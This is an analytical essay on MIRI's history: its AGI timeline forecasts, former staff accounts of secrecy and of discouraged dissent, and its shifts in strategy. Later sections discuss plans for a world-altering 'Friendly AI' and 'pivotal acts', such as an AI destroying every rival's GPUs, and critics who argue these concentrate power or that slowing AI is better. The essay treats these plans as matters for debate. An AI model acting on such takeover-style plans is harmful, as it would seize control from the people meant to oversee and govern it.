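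The evidence from MIRI about money is mixed. In its December 2017 appeal, it referred donors to the *Fire Alarm* essay and the April statement for its new views, and announced plans for rapid growth. By then it had raised around $3.16 million that year. But MIRI also told long-time supporters, in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), that this might be a better year than usual to fund other projects because its own reserves were so healthy. An organisation running a scam would be unlikely to write that, but a sincere one can still be biased, and may never notice that the AGI dates it finds persuasive also bring in donations.

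### The 2017 dates in late 2026

By October 2026 the five-year forecasts had failed, and 2024, the earliest of the Oxford medians, had passed without AGI. Yudkowsky's bet had more than three years left to run. The middle Oxford date, 2034, still looks plausible. In July 2026 the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported later medians of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among forecasters with excellent records. Those dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, and they use a demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

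AGI arriving in 2034 would not show that anyone had debated strategy well. A person could have copied the date from a friend, sincerely believed it for seventeen years and spent all that time on research that nobody used. Likewise, the early dates could be correct even if Taylor was right about the motives behind them.

### What an emergency justifies

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, was one of the leaders whose timelines Riceissa had asked about. By 2022 people had told her they were putting parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency. Salamon (2022) argued in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* that what it makes sense to give up depends on how long the emergency lasts and how well people know what to do about it.

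She argues that many ways of getting more done now, such as skipping sleep, running up debts or calling in favours, leave people able to do less later. Staying up may make sense for someone with a job to finish in the next five hours, but someone who wants to achieve as much as possible over a year should probably go to bed.

Knowledge matters because a sacrifice makes sense only when people know what it will achieve. If a homeowner knows that paying the mortgage will save her house, it may be worth working long hours at a job that dulls her mind. If she did not know what would save the house, she would do better to stay rested, curious and on good terms with her friends, since she could not predict which of her abilities she would need. Salamon thinks this holds even when the danger is very great and very close.

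Salamon would not have been surprised if the period of greatest risk from AI were a couple of years away, or more than thirty. She was much surer that nobody had an accurate map of how to make AI safe, and she said her conclusion depended more on this than on dates. She wanted people to build abilities that would help in many futures, including scientific knowledge, practice at doing things in groups, and trust in one another's words. She was not excited about people exhausting themselves on a particular path when, for all she knew, they might contribute as much by developing more general abilities.

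Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments, though he stressed how unsure he was. He suggested that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. It might be best for them to try working that hard, and to leave the field for good if they burn out. This makes most sense if work done now is worth much more than work done later, for instance because many more people will soon want to do it.

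Salamon replied that she would agree if safety depended on one engineering project over the next year or two, but she did not think it did. She thought AGI was probably more than two years away and perhaps more than five, and that people who stayed clear-headed would become more useful with experience. She recalled telling herself in 2009 that she only needed to work hard for five years, or maybe ten, and could cut corners, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort. Thirteen years later, she still thought her work mattered to it.

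In her reply, she also applied the argument to strategy. She wrote that the field was still confused, so it needed people who would notice small mismatches between what they were doing and what made sense, and who could reverse a decision even if they lost face. She expected more of this from people working 35 hours a week than from those working 60. She also thought that when people talk about each other as means to an end, they become more afraid of one another and less willing to share their views or question the accepted story. These are one experienced person's impressions, and Salamon called some of them hard to justify.

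Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, liked the post but objected that it seemed to set ordinary life against work on AI. Parents want their children to live long and happy lives, and he thought this depended largely on whether the arrival of AGI went well, so preventing a catastrophe was part of wanting a family. He suspected that she was reacting to a community that worked too hard, when many readers needed to hear nearly the opposite, that they were asking too little of themselves and could do harder things without breaking.

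Salamon answered partly from her own experience. Around 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait, because of short timelines and what she might contribute. She consulted the people around her, and most of them thought the decision sound, both then and a few years later. In hindsight she believed it had led to a "bleached out depression" in which she found it hard to care about anything and easier to go through the motions of trying. Bensinger said this moved him towards her view. This is one person's account of the causes of her unhappiness, but in it she considered a decision carefully, took advice from well-meaning friends, and still came to regret it. Her friends belonged to the same circle and may have shared the assumption that most needed checking.

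Another commenter, steven0461, asked how an hour of repairing motorcycles or reading about ancient Egypt would help more than an extra hour of thinking about AI. Salamon had said she wanted people to have serious hobbies, but he thought she had not made the argument that would persuade them to. His objection is reasonable, because her principles explain why a person should not sacrifice everything to an uncertain plan but do not show how much any particular alternative is worth.

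She also became uneasy about her supporters, because the replies made her suspect that some had endorsed the post to take a stand against burnout. People can conform in favor of rest as easily as in favor of haste. If they treat a position as a rallying cry, she wrote, they stop sharing the kind of reasoning that could change anyone's mind.

One reader instead learned from the post that he found emergencies attractive. In a fire every move is forced, so he can act without awkwardness or difficult judgements. For someone like him, discussing strategy takes away one of the comforts of believing that time is short. Salamon raised a related worry in a passage she had cut and then posted as a comment. People pass on messages that something is an emergency, and people in a hurry are worse at noticing bad arguments. She recommended finding time to think slowly about any claim that seems designed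 to prevent that.

### What half a year of review is worth

A simple calculation, which uses invented numbers and doesn't come from any of these writers, shows how deadlines and confidence together affect whether it is worth stopping to rethink. Suppose a group has T years left and its current plan is right with probability q. It can stop work for r years to review the plan. If the plan is wrong, the review finds a right one with probability f. Suppose also that success is proportional to the time the group spends on a right plan.

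Without a review, the group can expect q × T years of useful work. With one, it has a better chance of holding a right plan but less time to carry it out, so it can expect (q + (1 − q)f) × (T − r). The review pays when

r/T < 1 − q/(q + (1 − q)f)

Suppose the review takes half a year and has a 30 per cent chance of finding a right plan if the current one is wrong. A group that gives its plan a 30 per cent chance of being right should hold the review if it has more than about 1.2 years left. A group that is 90 per cent confident should hold it only if it has more than about 15.5 years left. The table gives the same result starting from the deadline.

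| Years left | The half-year review pays if confidence in the plan is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 92% |
| 40 | 96% |

Having forty years rather than ten changes whether the review is worthwhile only for groups that are between 85 and 96 per cent sure of their plan. Even with seven years left, as the most alarmed of the eight Oxford researchers expected in 2017, the review is worthwhile for anyone less than 80 per cent sure. On these numbers, the disagreement about timelines mattered less than it seemed to, and a group deciding whether it had time to stop and think should have first asked how confident it was in its plan.

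The review can also add much more useful work than it takes away. With ten years left, it reduces expected useful work by about 2 per cent for a group that is 90 per cent confident, and increases it by about 60 per cent for a group that is 30 per cent confident.

In practice, a review may lead a group to abandon a plan that was right. If there is a one-in-twenty chance of that, the group that is 90 per cent confident should never hold this review, however much time it has, while the group that is 30 per cent confident should hold it almost as readily as before. A group can also repeat the review, with diminishing returns. Starting from 30 per cent, one review raises the chance of having a right plan to 51 per cent, and a second, equally good one raises it to about 66 per cent. But a group that stopped for half of every year would get little done.

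The formula also has no term for morale. Staff who have spent six months doubting their work may return to it with less energy, or leave. But a few people can usually review a plan while the rest carry on, so a review delays the work less than the formula implies. Success is also not always proportional to the time spent, since a mathematical theory that takes ten years to develop may be worth nothing after nine.

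The value of q usually comes from the members of the group. If members who have doubts keep quiet, the group will think the plan is safer than it is, and may decide against a review in which someone would have voiced those doubts.

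## What did MIRI staff report about voicing doubts?

Two former MIRI researchers have described at length what happened when they disagreed with the institute's leaders. Jessica Taylor worked there from 2015 to June 2017, and Thomas Kwa from September 2022 to September 2023. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI in Taylor's time and mentored Kwa's team, responded publicly to both. Several colleagues also responded publicly, and some remembered things very differently.

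Taylor turned down a better-paid job at Google to join MIRI, and she thinks she did some of her best research there. In October 2021, after a former member of Leverage Research wrote about that organisation, she published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She followed it in December with *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). An infohazard is information that does harm if it spreads. She wrote that she had posted little about MIRI before then largely because she was afraid. She and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander disagree about how much MIRI and the circle around Michael Vassar, a critic of MIRI, each contributed to her psychotic episode in October 2017.

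Most of the conversations she describes took place four years before she wrote about them. She heard some things herself and learned others second-hand, and some of her claims are her own interpretations.

### Arguing with the leaders

Taylor disagreed with MIRI's leaders about when AGI would arrive and how much to keep secret. They evidently knew, because she recalls "quite a lot of effort" to change her mind. People told her that AGI was probably coming soon and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. Such arguments alone are not evidence of pressure to conform, since colleagues who think someone is wrong about a matter of survival ought to argue with her.

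The worst argument came from somebody in the community, who may not have worked at MIRI. This person told Taylor that if she doubted AGI was near, she must think herself better than Yudkowsky at judging how well people reason. Taylor later added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of settling a question, which fits his essays on dissent. But a junior researcher who hears the argument can't answer it with evidence about AI, and must either claim to be wiser than MIRI's founder or drop the subject.

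She also reports, in *Occupational Infohazards*, that she suggested trying to persuade people at DeepMind to care about making AI safe. As she remembers it, Yudkowsky and Soares called this naive, because DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even if given good reasons, and they thought it reasonable for MIRI to compete by developing precursors to AGI itself. Talks like this gave her the impression that many organisations were going to destroy the world within twenty years and could not be reasoned with. She took part in the conversation, but this wider impression is her interpretation.

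Soares says he meant that persuading DeepMind's staff might take too long even if it was possible. Taylor remembers him calling it intractable, and points out that one written argument can reach many readers at once. If time was the obstacle, a researcher who expected AGI later than her bosses did could reasonably raise the idea again, but she had no reason to if the staff would not listen to anyone.

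A similar misunderstanding arose over MIRI's plan. Taylor had written that Soares often spoke of needing a plan that would make the whole future go well. In her example, a limited AI would design nanotechnology, which people would use to create a working copy of a human mind on a computer. Soares replied that he believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered but felt misconstrued. He said that this was his best concrete idea at the time, that he was not particularly confident in it, and that when he said "we" he meant humanity rather than MIRI. He had written back then that people make a concrete plan for reasons other than expecting it to work. Taylor answered that she had offered it only as an example, and she added a note to her post.

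Taylor also recalls Soares saying that the pieces needed for AGI probably already existed. He encouraged her to work out how they fit together but gave no hints, since hints would be dangerous. She concluded that he wanted her to pretend to have dangerous knowledge in order to join an inner circle. Soares says he did not mean that the pieces were likely to exist, and did not expect either of them to find a working design. Some readers took the request as an exercise in which even a bad design would help guide research. Taylor still thinks her understanding was reasonable, given what Soares said.

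Even if Soares is right about what he meant each time, the misunderstandings could have discouraged dissent. If a director is tentative about a plan and welcomes objections, but a researcher thinks the director is sure of it, the researcher will expect an argument and may decide that another one isn't worth having.

Taylor objected directly to Soares, MIRI's director, at least once. In 2017 she told him and others that a statement on MIRI's blog was misleading. He insisted that it was not a lie, because "excited" can describe a strong feeling without implying a happy one. By her account, he did not concede anything until 2021, when he admitted that he had posted "political banalities" on the blog while she worked there.

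### When a doubt seems dangerous

Taylor describes something close to heroic responsibility, though she does not use the term. As she noticed ways other people were not sufficient to make AI safe, she took on more and more of the burden, until it seemed uniquely her job. Leaders said AGI was probably less than twenty years away. Several people also said there would have been no real chance of saving the world without Yudkowsky.

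Feeling this responsible should make someone quick to speak up about a bad plan, but Taylor had also come to believe that ideas could do enormous harm. In *Occupational Infohazards* she writes that MIRI "coerced" her into seeing herself as extremely powerful and likely to cause immense damage by default. "Coerced" is her judgement, based on things people said to her. When she wanted to publish an estimate of when AI would arrive, someone discouraged her, saying that a real conversation about dates among rationalists would make AI come sooner. She says that people constantly urged her to consider the harm that publishing could do, but not the good it could do or the harm in concealment.

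In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor describes worrying for months that she might destroy everything by following certain thoughts instead of giving the leaders' position the benefit of the doubt. This worry is a stronger deterrent than the fear that a doubt will sound like an excuse. If a line of thought might bring on the catastrophe, a person who feels answerable for the outcome has a reason not to finish it, and that reason grows stronger the more answerable she feels. Heroic responsibility then discourages dissent, even though nobody has asked her to obey. This only happens to people who believe that a blog post or a private thought can matter so much, and Taylor attributes her own belief partly to hearing it for more than a year from people she respected.

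Taylor's claim that people discouraged her from engaging with critics rests on weaker evidence. The critic she found most helpful in 2017 was Vassar, who had run MIRI many years earlier. She wrote that Soares was unhappy about Vassar talking to "his" employees and distracting them. Soares says he was talking about someone else, and Taylor cannot remember who told her it was Vassar.

She also recalls Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, saying that Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". As Taylor understood it, Salamon feared that people who could not agree on a leader would lose the motivation to act. Salamon has since said that she was worried about bias, because Vassar was prompting only downvotes. Taylor says it did not sound that way at the time. In both accounts, Salamon worried about Vassar's effect on a colleague's private opinion of Yudkowsky, though neither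 describes a ban on talking to Vassar.

Taylor also feared retaliation, partly because of a rumour she had heard through someone at another company, though she would have bet strongly against the worst of what she imagined. Her fear may well have affected what she was willing to say, but it is poor evidence of what anyone at MIRI would have done.

### How secrecy can silence people who don't want to conform

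Taylor wrote that MIRI itself imposed less time pressure than Leverage did, even though MIRI's expectations about AGI implied a deadline. She did not complain of long hours. In her account, the belief that AGI would arrive soon restricted debate mainly by making MIRI secretive.

By 2017 many researchers were working on secret projects, and Taylor learned almost nothing about them. She and others were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because a person with a secret project would then have to reveal that it was secret. Instead they were supposed to go to Soares, who would put people with similar projects in touch. The corrections from Soares that Taylor added to her second post do not dispute these instructions.

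She left before the policy had fully developed. In 2018 MIRI decided not to publish its research by default. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris told readers that he could not answer many questions about his technical work because it was not public. He invited them to ask whatever they liked anyway. He seems to have been willing to hear criticism, but readers could offer very little without knowing what he was working on.

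The same obstacle can keep people inside an organisation quiet even if they are all brave. Three researchers out of ten might separately conclude that the main line of research is hopeless. If everyone talks freely, the three will probably find one another before long. But if each discusses projects only with the director, each may think she is the only doubter, while the director hears three complaints, months apart, and answers them one at a time. The rule Taylor describes applied to projects and did not forbid opinions about strategy, but it is hard to argue that a line of research is hopeless without saying what it is.

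Sometimes nobody has a doubt to express. One researcher may know that a method depends on an assumption, while another, on a different project, has found that the assumption is false, so neither can see the flaw alone.

Taylor's main objection was that nobody could check whether the secrecy was necessary. Staff and donors could not judge whether MIRI should hide dangerous information without knowing what that information was. She compared this to a black hole at the centre of the organisation, and concluded that the leaders were in effect asking people to submit to their personal authority. That is her interpretation, as is her suspicion that leaders used an air of superior knowledge to dismiss people who disagreed. But her point about checking does not depend on whether the leaders were sincere, because MIRI would have to treat its junior staff in much the same way whether the information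 was dangerous or its leaders only believed it was.

She adds that the rules made researchers suspicious of one another and of themselves. Withholding information from colleagues makes more sense if they have bad motives than if they have good ones, so she began to wonder about her own motives. The best example she can find of the leaders considering how all this might affect her is that they referred her to Salamon to learn how to keep secrets, an offer she did not take up.

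### Disagreement in Kwa's team

Five years after Taylor left, Kwa joined a small team trying to understand how advanced AI systems might think, and how their abilities might advance faster than the methods meant to keep them safe. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023) discussed how the work had gone, and three of Kwa's teammates then joined the conversation. Soares met with the team for about four hours a day, roughly one week in six.

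Kwa said that when Soares thought someone had misunderstood or taken a mistaken approach, he became visibly distressed and sad. "I think this conditioned us to express less disagreement with him," Kwa wrote. Kwa had a number of disagreements with Soares and guessed that he could be persuaded on about a third of them. He was too afraid to bring them all up, and expected Soares to stop talking to him out of despair if he did. Kwa censored himself because he feared Soares's reaction, and he does not connect this with a deadline or with the fate of the world.

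Kwa also complained that Soares and Yudkowsky would make surprising claims about AI in the tone of someone saying grass is green, without really explaining them. He had talked little with Yudkowsky and was relying partly on what others had told him, but his complaint fits with Soares's recollection that he and Taylor regularly misunderstood each other.

Kwa's teammates only partly agreed with him. Peter Barnett found the conversations with Soares uncomfortable and difficult in the ways Kwa described. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, wanted to "push back somewhat" and called his experience strongly positive. He said he had learned more in his months on the team than at any other time in his life, but he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of the problem. Vivek Hebbar was still excited about a direction he had started that June, which he said would not have existed without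 Soares. Neither Gillen nor Hebbar mentioned being afraid to disagree.

Soares gave his side after reading only parts of the conversation. As he remembered it, Hebbar had suggested the mentoring, and Soares had been happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his attention. They settled on an occasional arrangement that neither much liked. Soares also let Kwa try research outside the main project, even while Kwa was afraid to explain everything he thought was wrong with that project. Kwa worked on and off for months on two such ideas, one of them about how neural networks imitate a style. Soares told him that he didn't see how this work would help, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he had something to learn from it.

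Soares also withheld some of his views. Barnett thought the team had often needlessly lost months on work Soares did not consider promising. He guessed that Soares had wanted to see whether they would find good directions unaided, or believed that telling people what to do goes badly. Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas about AI private, because they were close to insights that could make AI more powerful. He thought good researchers could manage without them, and that the team's chances of success were too low to justify the risk of sharing them.

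The team needed his approval to pass on what he did share. Members were free to share their own ideas, but the purpose of the project was to absorb his way of thinking, so they had trouble telling which ideas were theirs. Before telling an outsider anything, they would have needed a long conversation about where each part had come from. Kwa said this "really disincentivized" them from sharing at all. When they finally talked to Shlegeris, he pointed out so many problems with the research and its purpose that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for any easy discoveries to be left. Of all these accounts, this one gives the clearest case of secrecy delaying a criticism that would have changed what somebody did.

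Kwa still wanted some secrecy. He argued that a team like his was unlikely to make a breakthrough all at once, so it could work openly until its results became impressive and then go private. That way, researchers would get outside criticism early on, when they are most likely to be on the wrong track. The plan relies on someone noticing in time that a result is dangerous. Gillen, however, thought the existing rules were basically reasonable.

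After the project, Barnett said he was stepping back to work out what he actually believed. He valued having learned to look at a proposal as Soares would and see how it would fail. But he was unsure whether to accept the outlook that came with it, which implied that almost everyone else in the field was confused.

### Keeping quiet for the sake of the mission

Kwa's account led other people to describe bad experiences with Soares, and LessWrong's moderators moved their comments to a separate page, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*. In one of them, a contractor who had helped run MIRI's office from September 2017 to June 2018 described angry outbursts from Soares about such things as bread running out and a flat bicycle tyre. Soares thought the descriptions were accurate but incomplete, and apologised.

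The contractor's reasons for staying silent for five years are relevant here, even though none of this concerned research or strategy. The contractor wanted to avoid trouble, doubted that people would listen, and "didn't want to interfere with saving the world". Kwa's account has since persuaded the contractor that this last reason was wrong. It is the most direct statement from anyone in these discussions that the mission itself was a reason to say nothing. A researcher with doubts about the plan could reason the same way, but would have an obvious reply that someone complaining about a person's temper would not, which is that a bad plan also interferes with saving the world.

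Another researcher wrote that a harsh exchange with Soares had ended their excitement about engaging with MIRI and its circle, and had reduced their enthusiasm for theoretical work on AI safety. Soares later expressed regret. An institute that loses people this way may never hear the objections of some of its best critics.

One reader of Soares's reply to Taylor suggested that the cause was MIRI's failure to decide whether it was a research institute or a campaign, rather than anybody's temper. The reader imagined a libertarian pressure group that hires honest economists. An economist there who notices signs that taxes sometimes help the economy will wonder whether it is safe to tell her boss. Similarly, people who campaign about AI need others to believe that the problem is extremely hard, while researchers need colleagues who keep asking why an easy solution wouldn't work. Someone else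 objected that MIRI could hardly be a campaign when it had said almost nothing in public for four years. That is a fair reply about MIRI's activities in 2021, but staff could still have felt that a hopeful result would be unwelcome.

### How common was it?

One colleague who had spent six years at CFAR and then at MIRI wrote that Taylor's experience was very unlike his own, but stressed that this did not make hers false. He argued that people should stop treating the two organisations as one thing, since a hundred hours with one senior member could be nothing like a hundred hours with another. Another commenter, who thought AGI was much nearer than Taylor did, agreed with her that MIRI had changed substantially around 2017 and that something important had been lost. Taylor herself had liked MIRI in 2015 and 2016, and was unsure how much of the later change was in the institute and how much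 was her own disillusionment.

These people all chose to write, so their accounts can't be used to estimate how widespread the pressure was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forty people have worked at an institute and four publish complaints about pressure to keep quiet. Perhaps ten people felt that pressure, or perhaps thirty-six did. People with painful memories have more reason than others to write, which makes the problem look bigger than it is. But those who are most afraid write nothing, and Taylor's four years of silence show how long that can last.

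Earlier accounts also prompted later ones. Taylor wrote after reading about Leverage, and the contractor after reading Kwa. This doesn't make their accounts less honest, but the similarities between them may not be independent confirmation. Taylor says she used the Leverage account to jog her memory and compared her experience with it point by point, which would tend to bring out the similarities.

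Kwa's team is the closest to a fair sample, because its members commented on the same project whether or not they had a grievance. Of the six people he named, including himself, four commented. One said he had been afraid to disagree, another had found the conversations similarly difficult, and two reported neither problem. An anonymous questionnaire sent to everyone who had ever worked at MIRI could collect accounts from people with and without grievances across the whole institute, but it would still miss any question about strategy that had not occurred to the respondents.

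## Which questions about MIRI's strategy were asked late?

MIRI was late to take up one large question: should a small, careful group try to build a safe AI before somebody else builds a dangerous one, or should people try to slow everyone down? An outsider put an early version of this question to the institute in 2004, but MIRI did not make stopping the development of powerful AI its main aim until 2023, and the nineteen-year delay needs explaining.

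### Five changes of plan

MIRI (2024) recounts its history in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities, including the rationalist community. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical foundations and on giving the small field outside MIRI a good start. Between 2017 and 2020 it worked mostly on more engineering-heavy safety research.

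In December 2020 Soares announced that this last effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it put policy and public argument ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI thus changed its plan five times in 23 years, and one of those changes reversed its founding purpose. Its willingness to publish this history suggests that it could tolerate questions about its strategy. But Soares judged failure by how much hope he and Yudkowsky still had, and readers can't tell from his announcement whether a junior researcher had lost hope two years earlier. Outsiders could hardly have told him sooner that the work was failing, because MIRI had kept much of it private.

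MIRI's latest change of strategy drew open disagreement from inside and outside the organization. In a footnote to the announcement, MIRI printed a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, a staff member. She thought research was still what MIRI did best, and she expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation in the next one to three years. One reader feared that MIRI was giving up on research too soon. The reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. Shared concepts had similarly kept physicists looking for the ether for decades.

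### The plan to build Friendly AI first

In MIRI's early years, Yudkowsky hoped to design a "Friendly AI", meaning one that would become far more capable than people and use its power for humanity's good without waiting for instructions. People around MIRI later called such a system a "sovereign", to distinguish it from an AI that carries out limited tasks.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that MIRI planned to build a Friendly AI in about 2013, and that people already had good enough reasons to reject the plan. He thinks the plan was bad even if making AI safe was easy, so he rejects the defence that it was worth a try because nobody then knew how hard that would be.

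Wei Dai's reasons are partly philosophical. The designers would have had to build in an answer to what is good, which philosophers disagree about, and settle on it by a deadline. They would also have had to find every hidden flaw by themselves. A cautious team would then have refused to switch the system on, making the plan pointless, and only a reckless team would have switched it on. He compares this with cryptography, where experts have published security proofs for the whole field to check and discovered years later that an assumption was false. A small team working in a hurry and in secret would have far less protection against its own mistakes.

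He also objects that success would have given a few people control over the world's future, which most people would have refused them if asked. He thinks the plan encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and drew attention away from anyone who wanted to slow it.

Wei Dai had said some of this long before. In 2004 he suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring ways to enhance human intelligence. Around 2011 he proposed producing more geniuses, for instance by embryo selection, and trying to delay all significant work on AI until they had grown up. He also asked Yudkowsky how anyone would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. Wei Dai notes that Yudkowsky left many of his posts and comments unanswered. Wei Dai concedes that he can explain the problem of hidden flaws better now than he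 could then, but he thinks MIRI should have seen it anyway.

### What did MIRI intend?

Wei Dai first described MIRI's plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world" in order to reduce the risk of extinction. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and he remembered the strategy as making technical progress, creating a public field of research, and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. He also saw a huge ethical difference between planning to seize power and advising whoever was going to build a powerful AI anyway.

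Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered staff discussing what an AI could do that would be big enough to secure the future. When she suggested using it to make billions of dollars, they told her it had to be much bigger than that. But she agreed that it was unclear how much of this MIRI expected to do itself. She also found an old passage reporting that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Wei Dai then changed his description to "a world-altering Friendly AI". After rereading the old discussions, Habryka accepted that people had seriously argued for going ahead and building Friendly AI, and against putting human enhancement first. He added that Yudkowsky had never claimed to be very sure of this.

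The correction matters because it removes an accusation of intent that the evidence did not support. The argument also shows how hard it had become to say what MIRI's strategy was, since two people who knew the institute well couldn't agree on it. A researcher who is unsure whether her institute means to build an AI or only to advise others will struggle to object to either.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended the old plan, though he called his defence about a quarter devil's advocacy. He doubted that DeepMind's founders had ever seen MIRI as a competitor. He thought Yudkowsky's talks and introductions may have drawn people into AI, but that MIRI could have separated these from its attempt to build something. He expected extra geniuses to speed up dangerous AI along with safety research, so that disaster would simply come sooner. He also argued that any project that builds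 such an AI will rely on disputed philosophy, miss hidden flaws and put a few people in a position to take power. He understood the case for MIRI's plan to be that it was very bad but every alternative was worse.

If that was the argument for the plan, MIRI would have had to compare the plan with the alternatives, including delay, because a list of its faults is not enough to judge it.

### Pivotal acts

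One commenter believed that MIRI replaced the sovereign with a more modest goal around 2016, though he wasn't confident of the date. Researchers would design a limited AI, use it to stabilise the world, and solve the full problem of Friendly AI afterwards. The stabilising step is called a "pivotal act", a single use of AI that ends the danger. The usual example is an AI that melts every GPU, the chip companies use to train AI systems. Wei Dai objects that people would start manufacturing new chips the next day.

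Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, disputed an argument he had heard from dozens of people in and around the rationalist and effective altruist communities, though he did not say that any of them worked at MIRI. They argued that AGI could cause human extinction and that, even if the first group to build it made it safe, another group would probably build an unsafe one later. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch accepted the premises but not the conclusion. He argued that a company will probably have other surprising systems before it has AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed such things possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology, so the company need not do everything itself, by force and at the last minute.

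Critch also thought the intention would do harm before anyone acted on it. Rival companies would be afraid and take more risks. Inside the group, a new employee who disagreed with the institution's usual story might look like someone who would betray the plan, and colleagues would start to distrust one another. His account shows how a secret plan to save the world could make dissent look like disloyalty, but he offered it as a prediction and gave no example of an organisation where this had happened.

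Several readers accepted Critch's warnings but denied that the argument for pivotal acts was a fallacy. They thought its supporters just had much less hope of persuading governments. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critch developed his alternative that June in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), which proposed that many people and institutions should change humanity's course together through many separate acts.

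### The case for slowing down

In December 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing AI down. Grace wrote that they had been ambitious enough to spend a decade and a half trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, yet thought it delusional to try to get large numbers of people to hold back.

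She pointed out that societies often slow valuable technologies, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy, because of worries about safety or ethics. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Grace also questioned whether AI developers were really in an arms race. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In her other versions, any building destroys everything, either certainly or with an even chance, and costs each player 10. One player's expected payoffs are then:

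| | No risk of disaster | Even chance of disaster | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If there is no risk of disaster, a player should build regardless of what the other does. If disaster is certain, neither should build. If the chance of disaster is even, each player should do the same as the other.

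The same arithmetic works for any probability of disaster, p. If the rival holds back, a player who builds gets 9 − 20p, so building is better only if p is below 45 per cent. If the rival builds, a player gets −1 − 10p by building too and −10 by holding back, so building is better until p reaches 90 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, the better choice depends on whether anyone can persuade the rival to stop.

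Many people at MIRI were at least that pessimistic. When an employee surveyed colleagues in about 2021, the five researchers who answered put the chance of AI going badly at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. Those figures do not fit neatly into the game, because it gives both players the same risk. Anyone who wanted a careful group to build first thought its AI would be safer than a rival's. Grace had a low opinion of her own models and claimed only that people had assumed a race without working it out.

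Grace gave several reasons for the neglect. Some were arguments people had made to her: that careful countries would lose to careless ones, that worldwide agreement was impossible, that a delay would only postpone death by a few years, and that calling for one would alienate friendly researchers at AI companies. She also gave less respectable reasons: people hoped to live to see the benefits of AI, enjoyed the intellectual project, disliked sounding opposed to technology, or pictured terrorism when they heard the words "slow down". She agreed with lc, another LessWrong writer, that there had been a "quasi-taboo". Grace was describing her own conversations, and warned that others in a large community might have had different ones.

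### Why the question took so long

If the mission and its deadline explained why MIRI was late to consider slowing AI down, we would expect some people there to have thought of it but kept quiet because time was short or because it would have sounded like giving up. Emails in which a manager refused to discuss the idea for lack of time would be stronger evidence. Wei Dai, Critch and Grace don't describe anything like this. The staff who reported hiding their doubts had other disagreements in mind, and they were afraid of upsetting a director or leaking dangerous ideas. Urgency is also an odd reason to neglect slowing AI down, since people who fear running out of time should want more of it.

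The pressure may have worked less directly. A group that means to finish first has to work quickly and in secret, which rules out the years of outside scrutiny that Wei Dai wanted. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) wrote that many people who knew about the danger had "largely kept silent about it over the years". But it was asking them to talk to their friends and families, so the passage concerns silence towards the public rather than towards one's director.

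Meanwhile, critics published freely and were widely read. According to LessWrong's index page *Slowing Down AI*, an April 2022 essay by lc on containing AI received 687 points and 138 comments, and Grace's essay received 558 points and 182 comments. In one discussion of getting leading researchers to stop, a participant withdrew the word "taboo" and said only that the idea had met a lot of "weird resistance". When MIRI announced its campaign to shut down frontier AI, a critic replied on the same page that he put the risk of extinction below 20 per cent and that MIRI's arguments seemed impossible to test.

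This is strong evidence that there was no general ban on dissent, and so is MIRI's admission that its own research had failed. It is weaker evidence that people in MIRI's offices felt free to dissent. The popular essays appeared after that admission, when MIRI had no settled plan to defend. Wei Dai, who objected much earlier, belonged to no in-person rationalist community and had no job there to lose.

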